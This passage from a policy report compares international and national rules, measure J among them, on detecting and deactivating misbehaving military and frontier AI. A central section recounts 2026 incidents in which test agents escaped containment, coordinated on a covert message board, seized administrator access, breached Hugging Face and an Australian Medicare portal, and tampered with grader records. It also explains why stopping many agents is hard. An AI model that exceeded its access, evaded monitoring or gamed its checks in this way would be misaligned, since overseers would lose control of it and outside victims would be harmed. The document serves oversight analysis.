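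This is close to measure J, since monitoring corresponds to detecting unintended consequences and corrective action to responding to them. It is firmer in that a president is giving orders to his own agencies, whereas the Declaration makes recommendations to governments. The reference to outcomes is also useful, because someone who watches only a model's activity may see a normal stream of reports and miss that they are false.

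The definition does not mention disengaging or deactivating, even as examples. Corrective action could mean shutting a model down or rewording an instruction and trying again. The definition also does not specify who acts or how quickly. A separate clause directs agencies to prioritize research on controllability, which suggests that officials do not regard the problem as solved.

Memorandum 11's definition of "AI incident response" may also prove too narrow. It covers dealing with degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including through malfunctions and attacks. An agent that performs very well while pursuing something nobody asked for would not easily fit this definition. The published text defines the phrase but doesn't use it again, so the wording will matter only if later guidance or the planned classified annex adopts it.

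Under a more specific rule on suppliers, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The last phrase might apply only to modifying a system, in which case a company could never hold an off switch. The White House's summary of the memorandum applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading too. That reading is probably the intended one, and it would allow a supplier to have an off switch that works only with the government's consent.

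As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. This also applies to subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers.

It is unclear whether this rule covers refusals trained into a model. A company that delivers a model and keeps no access to it cannot disable it. But if the model refuses to plan a certain kind of strike, an official might argue that the company has prevented its use. The answer may depend on whether the government knew of the refusals when it accepted the model.

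Klare and the privacy organisation EPIC disagree on whether the memorandum tightens or loosens control over AI. Klare regards it as a more cautious turn, partly because it requires rigorous testing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing risk, and that it offers no comparable framework for protecting rights. Both can be right, since a government can test its systems more thoroughly and also allow more uses of them.

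### One switch or two

The rule on suppliers could be seen as securing the ability to deactivate by giving it to the state, or as removing a second safeguard. The case for state control begins with accountability, since commanders answer for what their forces do and a company's executives do not. MeriTalk reported that when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can put operations at risk without intending sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the case.

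There are also practical reasons not to let a company shut off its model remotely. The company cannot see the battle, so it cannot judge whether stopping is safe. It might notice odd outputs and shut off a model that people on the ground are relying on to sort missile warnings. An enemy could also steal a remote switch and disable every copy of the model at once.

On the other hand, the supplier often knows the model best. It trained the model, and complaints from thousands of civilian customers may reveal a fault before any soldier encounters it. A supplier that cannot switch the model off can only warn the Pentagon, which might not act. The Pentagon would then be the user, the tester and the only party able to stop the system, while under pressure to finish the mission. The Government Accountability Office found gaps in monitoring in Pentagon projects, which gives some reason to doubt that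 the military will always be ready to switch a system off itself.

The two arguments conflict, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a military model goes dangerously wrong 10 times and works properly in 1,000 other operations. The military fails to stop 10 per cent of the dangerous cases, or one. A supplier with its own switch has less information and misses 40 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent, so the average number of unstopped failures falls from 1 to 0.4. But if the supplier also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the sound operations, it interrupts 10 of them.

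This trade-off is not worthwhile for an ordinary malfunction, because ten interruptions in wartime could easily cause more deaths than they prevent. It may be worthwhile for loss of control, since a single unstopped case could be far worse than ten interruptions. The calculation also assumes that the two parties fail independently. If both rely on the same flawed test, or the same model misleads both, the supplier's switch adds little.

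The rule changed nothing for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already had no way to switch it off. It matters more for models that suppliers run on their own computers, and it discourages anyone from building an emergency switch into a future military model. A reasonable compromise would be a switch that needs the consent of both the supplier and a designated officer, or a requirement that the Pentagon answer a supplier's warning within a fixed time. The looser reading of Memorandum 11 permits either arrangement, but the published text requires neither.

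Removing a company's ability to switch off a model also does not give the state a working way to do so. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents two experts' separate assessments of the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks that in practice a system will have to be "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a stronger requirement than "corrective action as needed", and agencies would have to write it into their own rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility sensible but doubts that everyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

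### Networks of agents and faster targeting

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for managing battles, supporting decisions and choosing targets. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster. He said human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. NDTV carried this remark in the same Bloomberg report that revealed the revised targeting doctrine.

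When AI agents pass work to one another, a fault in one may cause harm through another. Suppose one agent compares drone images, a second ranks possible targets and a third drafts a strike plan for an officer to approve. The ranking agent starts to treat ambulances as troop carriers. The officer sees only a strange plan and stops the planning agent, but the wrong ranking stays in a shared database, where another headquarters can use it. Stopping the ranking agent would be better, but plans based on its earlier output would still circulate. A full response would also include marking its recent work as suspect and alerting everyone who had received it.

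The choice of models affects how much operators have to stop. If all three agents run on the same model and the fault is in that model, stopping one agent is not enough. If they run on models from different suppliers, the army can shut down the faulty model and keep the others working. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, mainly to avoid depending on any one company. This should also make switching off a faulty model less disruptive, provided that staff have practised working with the replacement.

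Under the revised doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Operators would then have less time to stop a faulty system before it causes harm, and stopping it takes longer when they have to trace the fault through several agents.

The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems that call for clear ethical guidelines, but provides none. It also suggests having AI compare data about a target from several platforms. This could supply the independent information that the Patriot crew lacked in 2003, as long as the comparison does not use the model that made the original mistake.

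According to the official who spoke to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so for now an officer can stop a bad recommendation by not acting on it. If agents start actions themselves, as the doctrine envisions, the officer will need a command that stops the right agent and everything it has already started.

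## AI agents that left their tests in 2026: would measure J have applied?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on another company's computers, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. This was the largest of several incidents that year in which agents built on frontier models got out of tests meant to contain them. Unintended behavior triggers a response under measure J, and the agents' behavior was plainly unintended. But the developers were companies that were testing the models rather than deploying them, and no armed force was using them.

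### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but with more safeguards.

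OpenAI also let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, so their counts are approximate.

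The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents came to use the server as an unsanctioned message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

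The agents carried on until the server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that agents had gained administrator control, and closed the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board over the next five days. According to the blogger Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the first action the company could recover was on 9 July. On 11 July the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that serve its customers. Less than 13 hours after running their first command there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also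 copied private data and source code.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face still could not identify the model after reconstructing more than 17,000 events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

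By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for four days. Wijk and colleagues found that it had slowed on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. They could not establish why. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI decided to stop it.

A separate alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, led the company to its own agents. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the tests, agents took control of more of OpenAI's computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and learned that both had been tracking the same stolen credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

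The clean-up took longer. On 20 July responders blocked ExploitGym from running and shut off most of the research environment's routes to the internet. By 23 July they had reported that every workload using the experimental model's family had been shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family that had been running with little traffic.

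### An Australian health portal and three other organisations

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review older training and test runs. In mid-August the review found that OpenAI's models had also entered Australian government websites in June. In the most serious case, an experimental model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. According to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model instead got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

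Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the agent's access to the portal to 18 June. The government's systems had not detected it. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, and Services Australia took another five days to report it to the national cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays within the government too. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late warning and ordered an inquiry that would also examine why the government had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia*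 (2026).

OpenAI listed three more Australian agencies, but those cases were milder. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for instance, the agents failed to get past the access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three outside organisations during safety tests. Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that the company attributed this to a mistake that had given the models internet access. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) traced the misconfigured tests back to April in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

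### How long detection and response took

| What the agents entered | When they acted | Who noticed, and when | Developer's response | From act to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal server | 26 June | OpenAI, 27 June | Took the server offline on 5 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Blocked the test on 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's wider infrastructure | 19 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Began stopping the tests the same day | 5½ hours after the alert |
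| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, mid-August | Informed the agency on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, by late July | Disclosed the breaches in late July | Up to 3 or 4 months |

The first delay occurred because the responders misjudged how serious the problem was. OpenAI's monitoring tool had worked within a day, and the responders had correctly identified the test and had the power to end it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the July attack, although agents had learned during training to leave notes for one another and could have done so again in a later test.

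OpenAI has since introduced automatic monitors that examine agents' written reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, uncertainty had instead been a reason to let the test run. OpenAI claims that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made when it already knew what to look for.

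### Why many agents are harder to stop than one weapon

An operator can see a single drone turn the wrong way, but an agent's individual steps, such as opening a web page or downloading software, often look like ordinary work. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the records of many agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of those running. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had tampered with entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The cases they saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the program that marked their work rather than people, but an investigator who reads the same record can be misled just as easily.

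Large numbers of agents are also harder to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a stop command reaches each agent separately and works 99.9 per cent of the time. That would be excellent for a single weapon, but if failures are independent, the chance that 1,200 agents all stop is about 30 per cent (0.999^1,200). On average, about one agent would keep running, and it could pass on what the others had learned.

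A central switch avoids this problem by cutting off all the agents at once, but its operator has to know everywhere they are running. OpenAI found one more active version nine days after it had blocked the test, which suggests that even the owner may lack a complete list. In August the company was still developing a tool that would let responders halt tests across the organisation by type of agent or task.

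Stopping the agents also does not remove what they have left on shared computers. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found access material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator control. Responders therefore had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disable 311 places used for messages, and rebuild whole systems. OpenAI could not reach the programs that agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face had to remove them.

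A group of agents may also have no single commander to disable. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others delegated work further. Activity fell after the main coordinators' runs in the attack ended, so removing such agents may help. However, any agent that could read the board was able to take over.

A laboratory has much less reason to hesitate over halting a test than an army has over deactivating a military system. The laboratory loses some data and computing time, while the army could cause an aircraft to crash or leave a town without missile defence. On models resisting shutdown, Bengio and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they relied on evidence from before these incidents.

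### Faulty tests or loss of control?

OpenAI regards the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own trials, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and found that they could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

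On this view, developers mainly need to build better tests. Anthropic's explanation, an internet connection that should not have been there, also supports this view. Fortune (2026) also described the agents' conduct mildly, quoting Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's inquiry, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

One of the three outside investigators disagreed and, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. Some findings of the joint investigation support that alarm. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway. Of 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

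OpenAI's own review is also evidence that the test alone was not to blame. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the experimental model, and that in one of those runs the model had also made more attempts to probe computers it had no reason to access. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior, which made it more likely to recur. The agents therefore already had the tendency when they entered ExploitGym. The model that entered the Medicare portal was answering a question about spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test.

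Both explanations are partly right. The agents got out because the barriers were weak, and so many tried partly because of how they were trained. The barriers are easier to fix than the training, but a developer that fixed only the barriers would be relying on agents never finding another gap.

None of this was loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Responders at OpenAI were able to stop the tests once they decided to. On the three-step scale that Uuk and colleagues cite, the Hugging Face attack was probably "bounded", the middle step. But for several days in July, OpenAI had control of the agents only in principle, because the people who could have switched them off did not know there was a reason to.

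### Measure J and a company's test

Much of measure J fits these incidents well. OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended, and its intention is clearly the one that counts, because it was both the developer and the user. The word "failures" also fits, because the barriers around the tests failed, whether or not one thinks the models did. OpenAI needed the two abilities that the measure gives as examples, to detect and to respond.

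The measure nevertheless did not apply, because it is addressed to states and concerns "military AI capabilities". OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, and they were testing their own models for their own purposes. The United States endorsed the Declaration as a commitment about its armed forces' AI and did not agree to supervise private laboratories. Australia has also endorsed it, but this gave its government no claim on OpenAI.

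Even if a defence ministry had been using GPT-5.6 Sol in July, measure J would have covered the ministry's system, not the versions OpenAI was testing without safeguards. The ministry would still have had good reason to ask OpenAI what had happened, because two models from the same company may share training methods and therefore faults. The Declaration does not oblige the company to answer.

Even where measure J applies, it recommends having the ability to respond but does not specify when anyone must use it. On 27 June OpenAI had a working alarm, staff who could trace it to its source, and the means to end the test. An armed force with the same capabilities could have claimed to follow the measure and still suffered the same breach. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards addresses this omission better than anything in the Declaration, because it sets out what staff must do when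 they are unsure.

### The same test in a defence ministry

Suppose the cyber command of an endorsing state had built the experimental model and run ExploitGym on its own computers to decide whether to use the model in operations. The actor would then be a state, and the model would be a military AI capability in development. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for its measures to be applied at "relevant stages throughout the life cycle". A test in which agents attack software for days is surely such a stage.

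The general recommendation in measure J would therefore apply to the test. On the scale that Steene and Jenks propose, agents that can break into a foreign company's live servers would need strict safeguards, such as several independent barriers, constant monitoring and a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed.

The measure's example of a response fits less well, because it refers to "deployed systems" and a ministry could argue that a model under test is not one. The Declaration supports that argument by listing development and deployment separately, and an evaluation that comes before the decision to adopt a model belongs more naturally to development. On the other side, engineers often speak of deploying software when they start it on a server, and these agents were acting on other people's live systems.

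Measure J mentions deactivation only for deployed systems. If the measure is read like a legal text, this limit makes little difference, because deactivation is only an example even for those systems, and a ministry that could not stop its own test would struggle to call its safeguards appropriate. The limit may matter more in practice, because an official who uses the measure as a checklist will be reminded to build an off switch for a system in service, but not for the same system a month earlier in the laboratory, where these breaches took place.

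Measure I treats testing as a remedy, but testing a capable agent can itself cause the harm, so the ministry would also need safeguards for the test. Senior oversight under measure C might help. In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests resumed.

Another safeguard is to decide against deployment. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. A ministry that refused to field a model for the same reason would be following measure J's general recommendation. Cancelling a release protects future users, but not the people an agent might harm during testing.

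The case is less clear if the ministry pays a company to run the test on the company's computers. The model might count as a military AI capability in development, but the people who can stop it are not soldiers or officials. The state could carry out measure J only through its contract, for example by requiring the company to pause the test after any unexplained alarm and report the incident within a day. Such a contract would have mattered in June, when the on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

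A break-in would also be more serious for the victim if the agents came from a military test. If a foreign defence ministry's agents had entered the Medicare portal, Australian officials who found the traces could not have told whether it was an accident or espionage. Twelve weeks of silence would have made an accident harder to believe. Between rival states, such a break-in could provoke retaliation before anyone had established that it was accidental.

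The Declaration has no measure on warning a government or company harmed by an endorsing state's AI. Notification is not among measure J's examples. Prompt notice would have let Hugging Face or Services Australia change stolen passwords and look for programs left behind. According to The Business Times, Australia's review of the portal breach is examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report such incidents. A duty limited to companies would not cover a defence ministry that ran the same test.

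## Other international texts compared with measure J

Two civilian texts come closer than measure J to an international norm against losing control of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a firmer clause on stopping AI that misbehaves. The European Union (EU) has a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models that explicitly names loss of control. Among texts written for armed forces, measure J is arguably the closest, because it covers all military AI and is already agreed.

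Measure J does better on some of the five questions for a loss-of-control norm than on others, so another text could be stronger overall without doing well on all five. Measure J refers to failures and unintended behavior rather than to loss of control, and offers deactivation only as an example. It covers armed forces but not laboratories, and its general recommendation extends to testing. Each government checks its own compliance.

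### The summit texts from Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 states endorsed, including the United States but not China. Its nearest equivalent to measure J calls for "appropriate safeguards" to reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, which roughly matches the first half of the measure. The Blueprint does not mention deactivation or give any other example of how to respond once a system has gone wrong.

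The Blueprint goes further than the Declaration on human involvement. It calls for states to keep humans involved in the development, deployment and use of military AI, with measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. Diplomats use "control" here to mean who decides to attack. On checking military AI, states agreed only to keep discussing measures such as testing, continuous monitoring and national oversight.

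The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report, describes a non-binding document with 20 principles. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command and control, and call for risk assessments, robust testing and training, and for states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". The report mentions no principle on disengaging or deactivating a system.

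Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but neither the United States nor China. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal commitment. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the more concrete policies may not fully explain the fall from about 60 endorsements to 35. Still, the fall suggests that countries at a summit would now struggle to agree on anything stricter than measure J.

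### A stricter rule in the Geneva talks

The Geneva group on autonomous weapons has much wider participation than the Declaration. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties include the United States and four notable absentees from the Declaration's launch: China, Russia, India and Israel.

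The group's working draft of 18 December 2025 also had a better rule on deactivation. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed measures by which states should ensure human judgment and control over lethal autonomous weapons. One was to ensure that operators can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have built-in means of destroying, disabling or neutralising themselves.

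The draft improves on measure J. The word "timely" adds the condition that a stop must work before the harm occurs, and the on-board mechanisms address jamming, since a weapon that has lost its radio link can still disarm itself. A cheap loitering munition with no abort function and no self-destruct mechanism would clearly fall short of the draft, whereas under measure J its owner could argue that tests and careful launch orders were sufficient safeguards. But the "and/or" leaves a gap, because a munition that destroys itself after 40 minutes would satisfy the draft even if nobody could call it back before then.

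Another measure in the same list comes closer to the safety researchers' concern than anything in the Declaration. States should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during an operation. For example, a drone might be ordered to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked square. If its software widens the square because it has found no targets there, it has changed its own task, and an operator with a working off switch may not know there is a reason to use it. The draft does not mention loss of control, but a system's rewriting of its own limits is an early stage of it.

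The draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. This rule would prevent a sufficiently unpredictable weapon from being used at all, whereas deactivation is a remedy for one that has already gone wrong.

#### What states adopted in September 2026

The draft recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report with a "set of elements" for a future instrument. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed it.

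Statements by governments and campaigners about the text do not settle whether the deactivation measure survived. The December draft had five measures for human control. The draft that went to the last session had four, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC objected that a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, had disappeared. If that was the only measure removed, deactivation was still on the list in August. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Türkiye refers to the fourth measure in terms of "mission parameters", so the rule against a weapon changing its own task probably survived to the end in some form. The evidence that the deactivation measure survived is weaker, and it would be unsafe to call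 that measure agreed language.

Late changes weakened the text around it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cutting provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of design and development matters most for deactivation because engineers have to build a stop function before anyone can use it. The Declaration's negotiators made much the same cut in 2023, when they removed "design and engineer" from measure J.

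The ICRC had urged states to keep the requirements on predictability and reliability, which it considered essential to meaningful human control. An operator who cannot predict what a weapon normally does will be slow to notice when it does something else. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Austria wanted the adopted elements to be the basis for negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch thought they were sufficient for that.

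#### Which systems the Geneva text covers

The text applies to weapons only. The adopted description covers any set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill people in doing so, without a human operator stepping in (quoted in the lawyer Aurel Sari's commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

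Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon could not work without them. The chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, different parts may find, confirm and strike each target, and all of them "operate together" even if no single part is indispensable.

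This could bring some frontier models within the text. Suppose a general-purpose model ranks targets from drone images, a second program assigns a launcher, and the launcher fires without an operator's approval. The model is part of an autonomous weapon system on the broad reading, but under the older wording its owner could reply that the launcher works without it. The chair also recorded, in the transcript of 4 September, that the test is a system's capability and not its intended purpose, which applies fairly well to a general-purpose model.

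The Geneva text would still not cover a model that only recommends targets to an officer, or an agent that breaks into computers. It therefore would not have applied to AI agents like those that escaped from their tests in 2026, even if a defence ministry had been running them. Measure J's general recommendation would have covered a test run by a defence ministry.

#### Legal force and checking

At the November 2026 review conference, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC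 regretted a missed opportunity.

A majority of the convention's parties wanted to go further and negotiate binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humans should control how these weapons function, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of control. This is close to measure J, under which each government decides which safeguards are "appropriate".

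Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not create new legal obligations, require constant human control or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. This does not show how other states understand the elements, but a government that will not share its code is unlikely to let foreign inspectors confirm that a stop function exists. The December draft called only for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. These would not cover a weapon that behaved in an unintended but lawful way.

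The Geneva rule on deactivation is therefore better than measure J, but it covers a narrower set of machines and no version of it is in force yet. If states put the December wording into a protocol in 2028, it would matter more than measure J for autonomous weapons.

### The General Assembly and nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly's work on military AI has so far produced discussion but no standards. Its resolution of December 2025 arranged the informal talks held in June 2026 and contains no rule on stopping a system. The most relevant document is the secretary-general's report of June 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, the challenges it describes include "the loss of human control, especially in the context of the use of force". Because "especially" does not limit the phrase to the use of force, it could also include loss of control in the safety researchers' sense, though the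 examples in the debate mostly concern decisions to attack.

Several governments told the secretary-general that future talks should cover national regulation of private companies. This would be useful because no military text yet covers the laboratories. But only 31 states sent their views, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on military AI in general. The secretary-general recommended a dedicated process for military AI. The Security Council also discussed loss of human control in September 2025, but did not try to reach a decision.

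Statements on nuclear weapons have more powerful supporters. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control over decisions to use these weapons before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The secretary-general has urged every nuclear-armed state to agree. These statements matter because China, which joined neither the Declaration nor the Seoul Blueprint, accepted one of them. But they concern who orders a launch, and a government could honour them while its early-warning software behaved in ways that nobody could explain or stop. They overlap mainly with the nuclear measure that negotiators dropped from the Declaration, and very little with measure J.

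### The OECD's clause on misbehaving systems

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The revised principle on robustness, security and safety includes a new sentence stating that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that if AI systems risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour", they "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

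The OECD text closely resembles measure J, down to the word "appropriate", but it specifies a result: people should be able to override, repair or decommission the system. Measure J calls for safeguards and gives disengaging or deactivating a system as an example. A company following the OECD text might choose only one of its three options, and "decommission" suggests retiring a system permanently rather than stopping it in the middle of a task. Still, an owner who could do none of the three could not claim to follow the clause just by testing the system carefully.

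"Undesired" may also be a better word than "unintended". The public health agency whose prompts Claude refused did not want the refusals, whether or not Anthropic intended them. The OECD does not specify who must find the behavior undesired, but a user who finds it harmful does not have to prove that the engineers didn't intend it. "Safely" is a welcome addition because cutting a system's power can itself cause harm.

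The OECD Principles call on all AI actors, including companies that develop a model and organisations that run it, to apply them throughout the system's life. They therefore cover laboratory tests, and they have no military exclusion. By the time of the revision, 47 governments, counting the EU, had adhered to them, including the United States and Israel but not China, Russia or India. In 2019 those three had accepted G20 principles that drew on the OECD's, but the OECD added this clause five years later.

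The OECD deals with economic and social policy, and its members wrote the Principles with commerce and public administration in mind, so the absence of a military exclusion should not be read as a decision to regulate weapons. A defence ministry would not expect the Principles to govern its missiles, but it would find it harder to explain why they should not apply to its payroll software, which differs little from a large company's.

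The OECD Recommendation defines the hazard no more precisely than measure J does. Its term "undesired behaviour" covers both a chatbot that swears at customers and an agent that copies itself to other machines. The Recommendation is not binding either. An OECD committee monitors how governments implement it, but nobody inspects individual systems.

### The European Union's two rules

The EU's AI Act is the only text on this list whose stop function is already binding law. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to run a power grid, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

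These are the two abilities in measure J, detection and response, except that here they are requirements, although "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies them. The Act also deals with a question that measure J leaves open, namely when somebody has to use the switch. Under Article 26 an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff were unsure what an alarm meant and let their test run on. A hospital or a bank in a comparable position would have a legal reason to stop first. (OpenAI's test was not a high-risk system in use, so these articles would not have applied to it.)

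The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.
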